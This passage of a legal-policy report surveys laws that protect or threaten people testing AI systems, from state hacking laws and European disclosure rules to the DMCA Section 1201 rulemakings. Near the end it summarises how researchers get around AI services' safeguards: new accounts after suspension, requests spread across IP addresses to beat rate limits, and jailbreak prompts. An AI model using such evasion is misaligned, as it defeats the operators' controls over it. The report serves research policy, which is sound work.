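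A definition can protect researchers much more when it appears in the law that creates the crime. Washington State's Cybercrime Act of 2016, in section 9A.90.030 of the state code, excludes "white hat security research" from its definition of access without authorization. The term covers good-faith testing for security flaws if the tester uses the results mainly to promote security or safety. Under the same section, breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself make access unauthorized. A researcher in Seattle who checks whether a chatbot leaks customers' records therefore has a good defense against a state hacking charge. One who checks it for bias can rely only on the terms-of-service clause. The Washington law protects neither researcher from a CFAA charge or a contract claim. The exclusion is ten years old, so it is much better tested than anything in the new AI laws.

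### Defenses for a developer's own testing

Texas and Colorado both include adversarial testing in their AI laws in ways that benefit companies. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating against people. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through testing, including adversarial testing, or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred.

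Colorado's 2024 act, which covers AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, requires more. The company must find and cure the violation through red teaming, an internal review or feedback it encourages users to give. It must also follow a recognized framework for managing AI risks.

Under the Texas act, a developer could gain a defense if an outside researcher reports that its chatbot discriminates. The act does not protect the researcher, because the developer can still sue over how the researcher found the problem. It may help researchers indirectly, though, by giving developers a reason to welcome their reports.

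Nearly two years after Colorado's governor signed the act, no company had been able to use its defense. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, and the anonymous tracker *AI state legislation* reports that a federal magistrate judge then suspended its enforcement in April.

Other states are creating official roles for outside testers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest developers. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, California has enacted one bill under which a state agency will designate organizations to assess new frontier models, and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. An auditor working with the developer's permission faces much less risk under the CFAA, but these arrangements do not protect researchers who test a system without permission.

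These AI laws are too new to show how durable they are. California's has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027. California also expects to revise its law. A state department must review each year which models and developers the law covers, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025).

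### Federal preemption

Congress could preempt the state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges.

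Members of Congress tried again to override state law in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would do so for three years, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July commentary, explains that the bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and that its sponsor lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. The commentary also warns that, as the bill is drafted, the ban on state rules would remain even if a court struck down the bill's own transparency duties, leaving developers with neither set of duties.

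Researchers would lose little protection if the FRONTIER Act preempted state AI laws, because those laws give them hardly any. They might lose published safety standards and incident reports, which help outsiders decide what to test. The Act leaves general state law alone, so California's hacking law, which threatens researchers, and Washington's research exclusion, which protects them, would probably both survive. A state that wanted a lasting safe harbor would therefore do better to amend its hacking law than to add a clause to an AI act. Even then, it could protect researchers only from its own law, because no state can waive the CFAA or Section 1201.

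### Belgium and Portugal

Some European countries let people look for security flaws without the owner's permission. Belgium's protection took effect in February 2023. When the government replaced the surrounding law in 2024 to carry out the EU's new cybersecurity directive, it kept the protection but set stricter reporting deadlines. Portugal added a similar provision to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025.

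| | Belgium (law of April 26, 2024) | Portugal (Decree-Law 125/2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone without intent to defraud or cause harm | Anyone who seeks only to improve security and earns no more than normal professional pay |
| Owner's permission | Not needed, except for sensitive bodies such as the intelligence services | Not needed |
| Limits on the test | Only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw | Only what is necessary, with no phishing, malware, denial of service or altering of data |
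| Reporting | First report within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Immediate report to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority |
| Afterwards | No publication without the authority's consent | Data kept confidential and deleted within ten days of the fix |

Both laws help outsiders far more than the security-testing exception in Section 1201, which applies only with permission. Neither law requires a degree, a job or a license. But both cover only security flaws, so a researcher who measures bias would not qualify.

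Some of the conditions suit people who report a single bug, and even a security researcher might struggle to meet them. Someone studying how often chatbots leak personal data would normally keep the transcripts so that others could check the result, and Portugal's deletion rule makes that difficult. In Belgium, the authority could delay publication of the paper.

Belgium's protection has lasted almost four years and survived one major rewrite. Portugal's is only a year old. Latvia may follow. Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the Latvian defense ministry published a draft in July that would let researchers probe the systems of critical infrastructure operators and other essential services. Many AI developers would probably fall outside those categories.

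These laws excuse only offenses under the country's own criminal law. A researcher in Brussels who tests a chatbot hosted in California could meet every condition of the Belgian law and still face a CFAA suit in the United States.

### Britain's proposed defense for security researchers

The Computer Misuse Act 1990, the United Kingdom's main hacking law, has no defense for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. The government put the reform in its legislative program in May 2026. In The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers*, a spokesperson for CyberUp, which campaigns to reform the act, called this "a genuine turning point".

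The details were disappointing. According to people briefed on the plan, who spoke to The Record for *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defense would have four main limits:

- It would cover only scanning systems that are connected to the internet.
- The researcher would have to stop on finding a flaw, before confirming that it was real.
- The researcher would have to do the work personally and could not direct anyone else to do it.
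- Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, which currently means about 300 people, or 0.4% of the profession.

Nobody has settled whether an accredited person who has an AI agent do the scanning would meet the third condition. None of the five acts in the running case would be covered, because sending prompts to a chatbot isn't scanning.

The British government is reportedly worried that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover. British security companies answer that countries with looser laws, including Belgium, Germany and the United States, have reported no trouble prosecuting hackers. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that accreditation rules would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Ellis and the companies have the stronger argument, because an accredited person can still commit crimes, and limits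 on conduct, such as Portugal's ban on malware, address the risk more directly.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible, said it was still refining the proposal. It plans to put the defense in a National Security Bill, which CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described as forthcoming in mid-2026. Attempts to speed up the change have failed. A member of the House of Lords withdrew an amendment to the act in January 2025, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. In February 2026, a House of Commons committee debated two clauses that would only have required the government to review the issue, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* records, and adopted neither. Another review clause was on the Lords' agenda in September.

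Until Parliament changes the law, British researchers depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. One researcher, whose company works with the police, admitted to a senior officer that he or a colleague had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told him not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers told The Record that they cannot get professional insurance based on such assurances.

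### Britain's permission to test for child abuse imagery

Britain has gone much further on the narrow question of whether an AI model can generate sexual images of children. Making such an image is a crime in the UK even if no real child appears in it. A tester who gets a model to produce one, to show that its safeguards fail, may therefore commit the crime. In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed, describes this as a barrier to thorough testing. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson confirmed that testers could face prosecution.

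Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, address the problem in stages:

1. The act gives a government minister the power to create a defense through regulations.
2. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.
3. The minister then authorizes particular testers and can attach conditions.
4. An authorized tester who faces a charge for one of the listed offenses can use the defense in court.

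As of early December 2026 the government does not appear to have made the regulations, so nobody can use the defense yet.

The act defines the permitted work broadly, covering both investigating whether someone built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material and testing whether the technology can create it. The original bill dealt only with tools for generating child abuse images, but the government widened the power to include extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*). The minister can add offenses to the list or remove them with Parliament's approval.

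The defense does not cover offenses under the Computer Misuse Act, so an authorized tester who got around an account suspension to finish a test would have a defense for the images but not for the access. It also does not protect testers from contract claims. The scheme will work best for testers whom the developer has invited, or for people who download a model and run it on their own machines.

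It is unclear how open the scheme will be to outsiders. The statute refers to "persons", so an academic could in principle apply. Ministers have talked mainly about organizations: the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* likewise refers to "authorised organisations". (AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, helped to shape the law.)

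The conditions are also undecided. The regulations may impose a fee on testers and make breaking the conditions of an authorization a crime punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government plans to set up an expert group to prevent leaks of the images and look after testers, who may find the work distressing. Strict conditions are much easier to justify here than for research on biased answers, because a leaked image is much more likely to do serious harm than a leaked biased answer.

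The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* gives the Home Office's reasons for leaving so much to regulations: AI changes quickly, the conditions will be technical, and officials want to be able to authorize new testers promptly. These are good reasons, and the flexibility avoids outdated definitions.

The drawback is weaker protection for each tester. The power to create the defense has no end date, but the regulations can let the minister suspend or withdraw an authorization, and Parliament has no vote on individual cases. Section 111 does not mention appeals, although section 110 of the same act, which concerns age checks for people shown in pornography, expressly provides for appeals against a regulator's decisions. The minister could include a right of appeal in the regulations, and should, because a tester may publish findings that embarrass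 a developer the government wants to please.

Withdrawal would also create a problem for past work. A defense that covers a test when it takes place should still cover that test later, but possessing the images is a separate offense that continues for as long as the tester keeps them. Unless the regulations allow time to delete the material or hand it over, a tester who still has the images could become criminally liable as soon as the withdrawal takes effect.

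People without authorization have other defenses. The act creates an offense of making or possessing an AI tool designed for generating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years, though this was not yet in force in August 2026. The accused has a defense if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The Protection of Children Act 1978 has a narrower defense for making the images themselves, which requires the accused to prove that making the image was necessary for that purpose. An independent researcher could try either defense. The government evidently doesn't think companies can rely on them, since the Home Office memorandum describes testing under the existing law as blocked or legally risky.

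### The same tests under American law

The United States has no comparable scheme. Section 2252A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code prohibits knowingly possessing child pornography, which section 2256 defines to include computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child. Section 1466A covers obscene images of children more broadly, including drawings. Neither offense has an exception for testing AI. Possession is punishable by up to ten years in prison, and receiving or distributing the images carries a minimum of five.

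The closest thing to a safe harbor is a defense for someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. The defense was clearly written for people who come across the images by accident. A tester who sends a model a hundred prompts could exceed the limit within minutes and would have trouble arguing that the images were unwanted.

The Constitution gives slightly more protection. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge under section 1466A, holding that the First Amendment protects private possession of obscene material at home when it shows no real child. The government appealed. Even if the ruling stands, it would not cover images made in a university laboratory, and a tester cannot easily tell whether a generated face resembles a real child.

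American testers can check whether a filter rejects a prompt and stop before the model draws anything. This is safer, but it doesn't show what the model would have drawn, and federal law also punishes attempts. A British authorization would give an American company no defense to a US charge if the company ran the test on a server in Virginia.

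## Three-year copyright exemptions for research, 2000 to 2027

Since 2000, the Librarian of Congress has used a rulemaking held every three years to exempt some researchers from Section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks. Congress called the rulemaking a "fail-safe" in case the ban stopped people from using works in ways that copyright law allows. The current exemption for good-faith security research is more useful to most researchers than the permanent exceptions, but it will expire in October 2027 unless the Librarian renews it.

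### How the rulemaking works

A cycle takes well over a year. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current cycle in June, describes the procedure. Most of the dates below come from the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

1. **Petitions (by August 24, 2026).** Anyone can ask the Office to renew an exemption or to grant a new one. A request to widen an existing exemption counts as new.
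2. **Comments on renewals (by September 28, 2026).** Anyone can support or oppose a renewal.
3. **Proposed rule (October 28, 2026).** The Office announces which exemptions the Register of Copyrights intends to renew, and groups the remaining requests into classes.
4. **Three rounds of comment.** Supporters of a new exemption submit their full legal argument and evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents answer by February 22, 2027, and supporters reply by March 22. The replies may not raise new issues or evidence.
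5. **Hearings (spring 2027).** The Office questions participants by video about whatever remains unclear, and may send them written questions afterwards.
6. **Consultation.** The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on communications policy. The Register does not have to follow its advice.
7. **Recommendation and final rule (due by October 2027).** The Register recommends exemptions, with draft wording, and the Librarian adopts the rule.
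8. **Expiry (October 2030).** The new exemptions end unless the next rulemaking renews them.

The Librarian usually follows the Register's recommendation. In 2010, however, the Register recommended ending an exemption for e-books whose locks block read-aloud software, and the Librarian kept it.

The Register recommends an exemption only if a preponderance of the evidence supports it, meaning the need for it is more likely than not. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2018), supporters must show at least that the proposed use is probably not copyright infringement, and that the ban is harming that use or is likely to within three years. The statute also lists factors to weigh, including the ban's effect on research, teaching and criticism, and the effect of bypassing access controls on the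 market for the works.

Act (d) of the running case is breaking a chatbot application's encryption to inspect its filter for bias. To get an exemption for it, supporters would have to show that copying the program to study it is probably fair use and that the encryption prevents the research. If the developer already let outsiders inspect the filter, opponents could use that against the petition.

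The Librarian has no authority to lift the separate ban on distributing tools, so someone who cannot write the software needed to use an exemption may have no lawful way to get it. An exemption also does not override other laws, such as the CFAA, or the developer's terms of use.

### From blocked websites to video games

The closest precedent for act (d) is an exemption the Librarian granted in the first rulemaking, in 2000, for the encrypted lists of websites that commercial filtering software blocked. Critics wanted to see what the software was keeping from people in libraries and schools. The exemption did not require a security purpose, academic credentials or the company's permission. Even if it were still in force, it would not help the researcher today, because it covered only lists of internet locations. But it shows that the rulemaking once protected people who inspected a filter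 for unfairness.

The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2003, leaving out lists that served only to block things such as viruses and spam. It lapsed in 2006 because its supporters relied on the evidence from 2003 and didn't show that the filter was still just as secretive, though it may have been. A House committee had written that each rulemaking should assess the harm "de novo", meaning from the beginning, so the Office made supporters build the factual record again every three years.

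The first exemption for security research came out of a scandal over music CDs. In 2005 Sony BMG sold discs whose copy protection installed hidden software on customers' computers, which attackers could use to conceal their own programs. Princeton researchers Edward Felten and Alex Halderman had found problems with the software before the scandal broke but delayed publication while they consulted lawyers about the DMCA. In November 2006, after Sony BMG had recalled the discs, the Librarian allowed people to bypass this kind of copy protection on CDs they had bought, solely to test for, investigate or correct the security flaws it created or exploited.

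The CD exemption was due to expire in October 2009, but the next rulemaking ran late, and the Librarian extended the existing exemptions until July 27, 2010. Halderman asked for a broader replacement that would cover several kinds of work. Most of the evidence concerned SafeDisc and SecuROM, two copy-protection systems used on PC games, and the Librarian granted an exemption for PC games only. Losing the CD exemption probably did little harm, because record companies had largely stopped copy-protecting CDs, but a researcher who found a similar flaw in the protection on another kind of software had no exemption to rely on.

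The games exemption had two conditions that reappeared in later versions. Researchers had to use the results primarily to promote the security of the computer's owner or operator, and handle them in a way that did not facilitate copyright infringement or other violations of law.

Nobody asked for a security research exemption in the 2012 rulemaking, and the existing one for games lapsed after a little over two years. Researchers then had no temporary exemption for most devices until October 2016.

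### How phone unlocking was allowed, withdrawn and restored

The 2012 rulemaking also produced the best-known reversal among these exemptions. Phone companies used software locks to tie handsets to their own networks, and breaking a lock to switch to a competitor could violate Section 1201. The Librarian first allowed it in November 2006, after the Register concluded that the locks protected the companies' business model rather than their copyrights.

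The exemption applied only when the sole purpose of unlocking a phone was to connect lawfully to a network. In 2007, in a suit brought by the phone company TracFone, a federal court in Florida held that the exemption did not protect people who unlocked handsets to resell them for profit. In 2010 the Librarian renewed the exemption but limited it to used phones and to people who owned their copy of the phone's software.

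In October 2012 the Librarian kept the exemption for older phones and withdrew it for new ones. Customers who bought a phone after January 26, 2013, 90 days after the rule took effect, needed the phone company's permission to unlock it. Since 2010, an appeals court had ruled in *Vernor v. Autodesk* that software customers may be licensees rather than owners, which weakened the argument that people were only using something they owned. Unlocked phones had also become easier to buy, and many companies would unlock a phone on request, so the Register saw less need for an exemption. NTIA disagreed and supported keeping it for new phones.

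More than 114,000 people signed a petition on the White House website, and in March 2013 the White House agreed that unlocking should be legal. That December, the large phone companies promised to unlock customers' phones once they were paid for. On August 1, 2014, President Obama signed the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which both houses of Congress had passed without opposition. The act replaced the 2012 wording with the 2010 wording. It also allowed owners to have someone else unlock their phones, and required the Librarian to consider adding tablets and other wireless devices in the next rulemaking.

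Congress did not make the exemption permanent, so the restored wording would have expired in 2015 without renewal. The Librarian has renewed it in every rulemaking since, and it now covers wireless devices in general. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's final rule (2024), nobody opposed the most recent renewal.

Buyers of new phones therefore went without an exemption for about eighteen months. The act did not protect people who had unlocked their phones in the meantime, unlike the 2015 cybersecurity act, which continues to protect what people did before it expired. Few phone owners were likely to be sued for unlocking, but a researcher who publishes a paper on breaking a lock is much easier to find.

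Independent researchers should not count on Congress to restore a lapsed exemption for them, as it did for phone unlocking. Phone locks annoyed millions of voters. Congress did nothing when the security exemption for PC games lapsed in the same rulemaking.

In the 2012 decision, the phone companies' willingness to unlock phones on request counted against a legal right to unlock them without asking. If AI developers set up access programs for outside researchers, opponents of an exemption could similarly argue that researchers no longer need one. The Register might reply that a program the developer can close at any time is a poor substitute, but the phone companies' policies were also voluntary.

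### The security exemption of 2015

By 2015 researchers wanted to test cars, medical devices and household electronics, all of which ran on locked software. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, described many of these locks and devices in his initial comments, according to a later filing by the digital rights group CDT (2016). The Librarian responded with an exemption that covered far more than CDs or games.

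It applied to software on three groups of lawfully acquired devices:

- devices designed mainly for individual consumers, with voting machines expressly included
- motorized land vehicles
- medical implants and their personal monitoring systems, as long as no patient was using them or would use them later

Researchers had to act in good faith, solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and work in a "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm. They also had to comply with every other applicable law, including the CFAA. A researcher who broke a state law during a test could therefore also lose the copyright exemption, even if that law had nothing to do with copyright.

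The exemption did not take effect for twelve months, except for voting machines. Federal agencies responsible for vehicles, the environment and medical devices had raised concerns, and the delay gave them time to prepare. The exemption still expired in October 2018, so the delay left researchers two years to use it instead of three. A doctoral student who began planning a study of car software when the Librarian announced the rule could not lawfully break a lock under it until October 2016.

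### Streamlined renewal and the changes since 2018

Proving everything again every three years took a lot of work. Tushnet (2016), in *1201 roundtable, evidentiary and procedural issues in rulemaking process*, put the work at 500 to 600 hours for the Organization for Transformative Works, a nonprofit that represents fan artists. Reid testified to the Senate that organizations seeking to make e-books accessible had returned to the Copyright Office six more times to keep a single exemption.

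In 2017 the Office reconsidered its reading of the statute and decided that it could rely on evidence from an earlier rulemaking if that evidence was still reliable. It then introduced streamlined renewal for the 2018 cycle. A petitioner now fills in a short form and declares, from personal knowledge, that people still need the exemption and that the relevant facts and law have not materially changed. One or two paragraphs of explanation are normally enough. The petitioner need not have taken part in an earlier rulemaking.

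An opponent can stop the streamlined renewal only with "meaningful opposition", which means evidence, rather than speculation, that the old record is no longer a sound basis for the exemption. For example, a new court ruling might change whether a use infringes copyright, or a new business model might change the market for the work. If the opposition is meaningful, the exemption goes through the full procedure alongside the new requests and may still be granted.

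In the procedure's first use, the Office received 39 renewal petitions and one comment opposing a renewal, and the Librarian renewed every exemption from 2015. Total submissions in response to the proposed rule fell from about 40,000 in the 2015 cycle to 181. The drop overstates the effort saved, because the 40,000 almost certainly included many short messages from organized campaigns, but researchers no longer had to spend time defending exemptions they already had.

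Petitioners asked for a broader exemption, and in 2018 the Librarian removed the list of eligible devices, so the exemption now covers software on any lawfully acquired device. It also covers software on other people's computers and networks if the owner or operator authorizes the work. The Librarian dropped the word "controlled" from the requirement for a safe environment. That word had worried researchers who needed to test systems under realistic conditions. During the rulemaking, the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in support of many of the changes. The letter probably helped, because software companies have difficulty arguing that an exemption will assist criminals when federal prosecutors support it.

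In 2021 the Librarian removed the condition that researchers comply with all other laws and replaced it with a warning that the exemption is no defense to liability under those laws. Researchers can still be sued under the CFAA, but losing such a suit no longer automatically makes them liable under Section 1201 too. In this respect the temporary exemption is safer than the permanent exceptions for encryption research and security testing, which still do not apply if the researcher violates the CFAA.

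In 2021 the Librarian granted only part of what researchers asked for, and kept the requirement that the work be solely for security research. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, had asked for an exemption for research into privacy problems, but the Librarian did not add wording for it. Someone investigating an application that collects personal data as its designers intended may therefore have trouble arguing that the collection is a security flaw.

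The same rulemaking created two exemptions for text and data mining, the use of software to analyze large collections of works. They allow researchers at nonprofit universities to bypass the digital locks on films and e-books for scholarly research and teaching. In 2024 the Librarian changed them to let researchers at other universities use the resulting collections for their own studies. The exemptions could help someone assemble material for testing an AI system, but they do not cover breaking into the system's software.

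The 2024 cycle left the security research exemption unchanged. Nobody opposed its renewal, and a group of security and policy professionals wrote in support. The petitioners seeking renewal cited professors' work on voting machines, smartphones and devices used in the financial industry. A separate petition to exempt AI trustworthiness research failed.

| Rulemaking | Exemption most relevant to testers | What happened |
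|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Lists of websites blocked by filtering software | Granted |
| 2003 | The same lists, with exclusions | Renewed and narrowed |
| 2006 | CDs whose copy protection creates security flaws | Granted; filter lists lapsed |
| 2010 | PC games, for security research | Granted; CDs lapsed |
| 2012 | None | PC games lapsed |
| 2015 | Software on three groups of devices, for security research | Granted, mostly with a year's delay |
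| 2018 | Software on any lawfully acquired device, or on other systems with permission | Renewed and widened |
| 2021 | The same software | Renewed, with the condition on other laws removed |
| 2024 | The same software | Renewed without change |
| 2027 | The same software | Renewal proposed in October 2026 |

The current wording would protect a researcher who decrypts a chatbot application on their own phone to find out whether it leaks users' conversations. The work must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the results primarily to improve security or safety. The wording would not protect the researcher in act (d), who is looking for bias. It also would not protect anyone who bypasses a lock on the developer's servers without permission, because those are not devices they have acquired.

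### The renewals proposed for 2027

In the current cycle, the U.S. Copyright Office received 43 renewal petitions. On October 28, 2026, it announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists 27 exemptions, including one for good-faith security research, so 26 are likely to be renewed. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, also lists security research and both text and data mining exemptions among the proposed renewals.

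These renewals are not yet final. The existing exemptions remain in force until October 2027, when the Librarian is due to adopt the next set. In the three previous cycles, the Librarian renewed every exemption that the Office had proposed to renew at this stage. The outcome is less certain this time because the president's power to remove the Register is in legal dispute. The case was still before an appeals court, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

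Renewal can be very easy when nobody objects. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg describes asking the Office in August to renew an exemption that lets people use other companies' materials in 3D printers. Nobody opposed the request, and the October notice included the exemption among the renewals.

In the 2024 cycle, three organizations opposed the streamlined renewal of the medical device exemption. They argued that it undermined safety rules for medical equipment and that a recent Supreme Court ruling on fair use had undercut its legal basis. The Register replied that the rulemaking is about copyright, that people who use an exemption must still follow safety rules, and that the Court's ruling did not substantially change the analysis. The Librarian renewed the exemption.

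In 2026 AdvaMed, which represents device makers and opposed the exemption, submitted new evidence in sworn declarations from company executives, as Gayed reports. It argued that the software used to service a machine is a separate work from the software that runs it, with its own locks and market. The Office decided that this might make the old record unreliable and moved the exemption into the full procedure, without deciding that the device makers were right. Hospitals and repair companies will now have to submit new evidence, but they may still keep the exemption.

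A software company that wanted to end the security research exemption could try the same approach. It might document a market for licensed access to its code, or show that its own program for outside testers has made circumvention unnecessary. There is no sign of such a campaign, and the exemption has well-organized defenders. But the medical device exemption also survived opposition in 2024, and its opponents returned with stronger evidence in the next cycle.

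Eight petitioners asked to renew the medical device exemption, and the Office disregarded one petition because it consisted of only two brief sentences. This made no difference because there were seven others, but an exemption with a single petitioner could be lost through a similarly careless petition.

The other requests in this cycle require much more work. The Office grouped 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, along with the contested medical device renewal, into ten classes. In *Unbalanced Interests*, a report for New York University's Engelberg Center, Weinberg (2026) estimates that public interest groups spent thousands of hours on the 2024 cycle and concludes that the benefits were marginal. Weinberg has taken part in the process since the 2010 cycle and is plainly tired of it. Weinberg's conclusion seems too harsh for security researchers, whose exemption has become much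 broader since 2015 and now takes little work to renew. It is fairer for people who still need a new exemption, because streamlined renewal does not help them.

### What "temporary" has meant in practice

Before 2018, temporary exemptions often lapsed. The rulemakings of 2006, 2010 and 2012 began with a combined 16 exemptions, five of which lapsed completely, not counting the withdrawal of phone unlocking for new phones. Testers did worse than average. Their three early exemptions, for filter lists, CDs and PC games, received one renewal in total, and all three had lapsed by October 2012.

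Only one exemption has lapsed since 2018. It allowed players with physical disabilities to use alternative controllers with video games. Nobody had opposed it, but it ended in 2024 because no one petitioned to renew it. The security research exemption has been renewed three times, in 2018, 2021 and 2024, and the Office has proposed a fourth renewal.

The change in procedure explains much of this. An exemption used to lapse unless someone proved the need for it again, but now an opponent has to give the Office a reason to reopen the question. The exemptions have also become less likely to go out of date. Those of 2006 and 2010 each covered a single type of product, and the 2006 exemption became irrelevant when record companies changed their discs. The current exemption covers computer programs on any lawfully acquired device, so it does not depend on a particular technology.

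Streamlined renewal is fairly easy to undo, however. The Office, not Congress, created it by reinterpreting Section 1201, and a future Register could return to the old interpretation, which has some support in the 1998 committee report. Even now, the Office says that an earlier exemption creates no presumption in favor of renewal. The Librarian must still make a new decision for each three-year period, and researchers have no right to a favorable one.

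The protection is stronger during each three-year period than its reputation suggests. Section 1201 gives the Librarian no procedure for canceling an exemption early, and the exemption binds private plaintiffs as well as prosecutors. A change of president mid-period does not by itself affect it. Congress could repeal it at any time, but Congress has overridden one of these rules only once, to restore an exemption.

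The risk is greatest for long projects. Suppose a researcher decrypts a chatbot application in March 2027 to look for a security flaw and meets the conditions of the current exemption. If the Librarian unexpectedly let the exemption lapse that October, the test would remain lawful under Section 1201. But if a journal's reviewers asked the researcher in December to repeat the test on the latest version, breaking the encryption again could be illegal.

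## The 2024 refusal of an exemption for AI research

The security research exemption does not cover people who test AI systems for bias. A group of researchers and security organizations sought an exemption for this testing in the 2024 rulemaking but did not get one. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended the refusal but wrote that most of the testing the group described probably did not violate Section 1201. Her reasoning takes up 34 pages of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), under the heading Class 4.

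### What the researchers asked for

The request began with a short petition from Jonathan Weiss, who wanted people to be allowed to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". Weiss proposed no wording for the rule and did not speak at the hearing.

Other supporters soon asked for a broader exemption. They included HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for good-faith security research. They wanted the exemption to cover other harms, such as copyright infringement and sexual imagery, and AI systems that do not generate content. The council first called this "alignment" research but switched to "trustworthiness" after academics led by Kevin Klyman argued that the latter term was more common and more broadly defined. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section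 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) lists Shayne Longpre, lead author of *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, among the speakers.

The supporters described three barriers to their work and how researchers get past them. A company can close a researcher's account, and the researcher might then open a new one with a different credit card and phone number, or use a colleague's account. Companies also set rate limits, and a researcher who hits one might spread the requests over several internet addresses. The third barrier is the safeguards that stop a model from giving unwanted answers, which researchers get past with jailbreak prompts.

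John Lynch, who headed the Justice Department's computer crime section, wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. Senator Mark Warner did the same in May. The Register mentioned the letters only briefly, probably because she already agreed that the research was valuable. The dispute was over whether Section 1201 hindered that research.

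Three groups opposed the petition: ACT, a trade association for app makers; two organizations concerned with the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators. They objected that the exemption was far too broad. Manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for breaking into AI systems might also allow people to break the digital locks on films. The opponents also thought it was too early to make rules for such a new technology, and said that the supporters had not identified any lock that researchers needed to break.

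The copyright owners had to read Section 1201 narrowly to make that last argument. The disc organizations wrote that getting around safety guardrails "does not provide any more or less access to the underlying copyrighted work". Joint Creators said the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which the Office has no power to waive. A researcher sued over a jailbreak prompt could quote both statements, but they would not bind an AI developer, and no leading developer opposed the petition under its own name.

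### Why the Register said no

The Register first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that people use over the internet while the software stays on the company's servers, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, because all the evidence of obstruction concerned these services. Nobody had given an example of Section 1201 hindering research on AI software that the researcher had downloaded. The academics' own evidence suggested that it did not. They said that outside testing had concentrated on Meta's downloadable models because no company could close the tester's account.

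The supporters modeled their draft exemption on the one for security research. The draft covered devices that the researcher had lawfully acquired, and other systems only if the owner or operator agreed to the work. People who test ChatGPT without OpenAI's permission meet neither condition, so the draft would not have helped the researchers whose problems the supporters described.

The Register agreed with the supporters on fair use, writing that all four of the factors courts weigh would favor the researchers if a copyright owner had a claim at all. The supporters had argued that the research is noncommercial, produces information about a system, deals with functional code, copies very little, and does not replace the product. The Register was less sure that researchers reach a copyrighted work in the first place. Some programs in an AI service are probably copyrighted, but no one had settled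 whether models are, or whether a user typing into a website ever gains access to one.

The petition failed on causation. Supporters of an exemption must show that they could do the research if the ban did not exist, and the Register concluded that the harm came from the companies' control of their own platforms. A company can suspend an account, change a model in the middle of a study or hide technical output that it used to provide, regardless of Section 1201. She cited Longpre's own paper against the petition, quoting its statement that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions".

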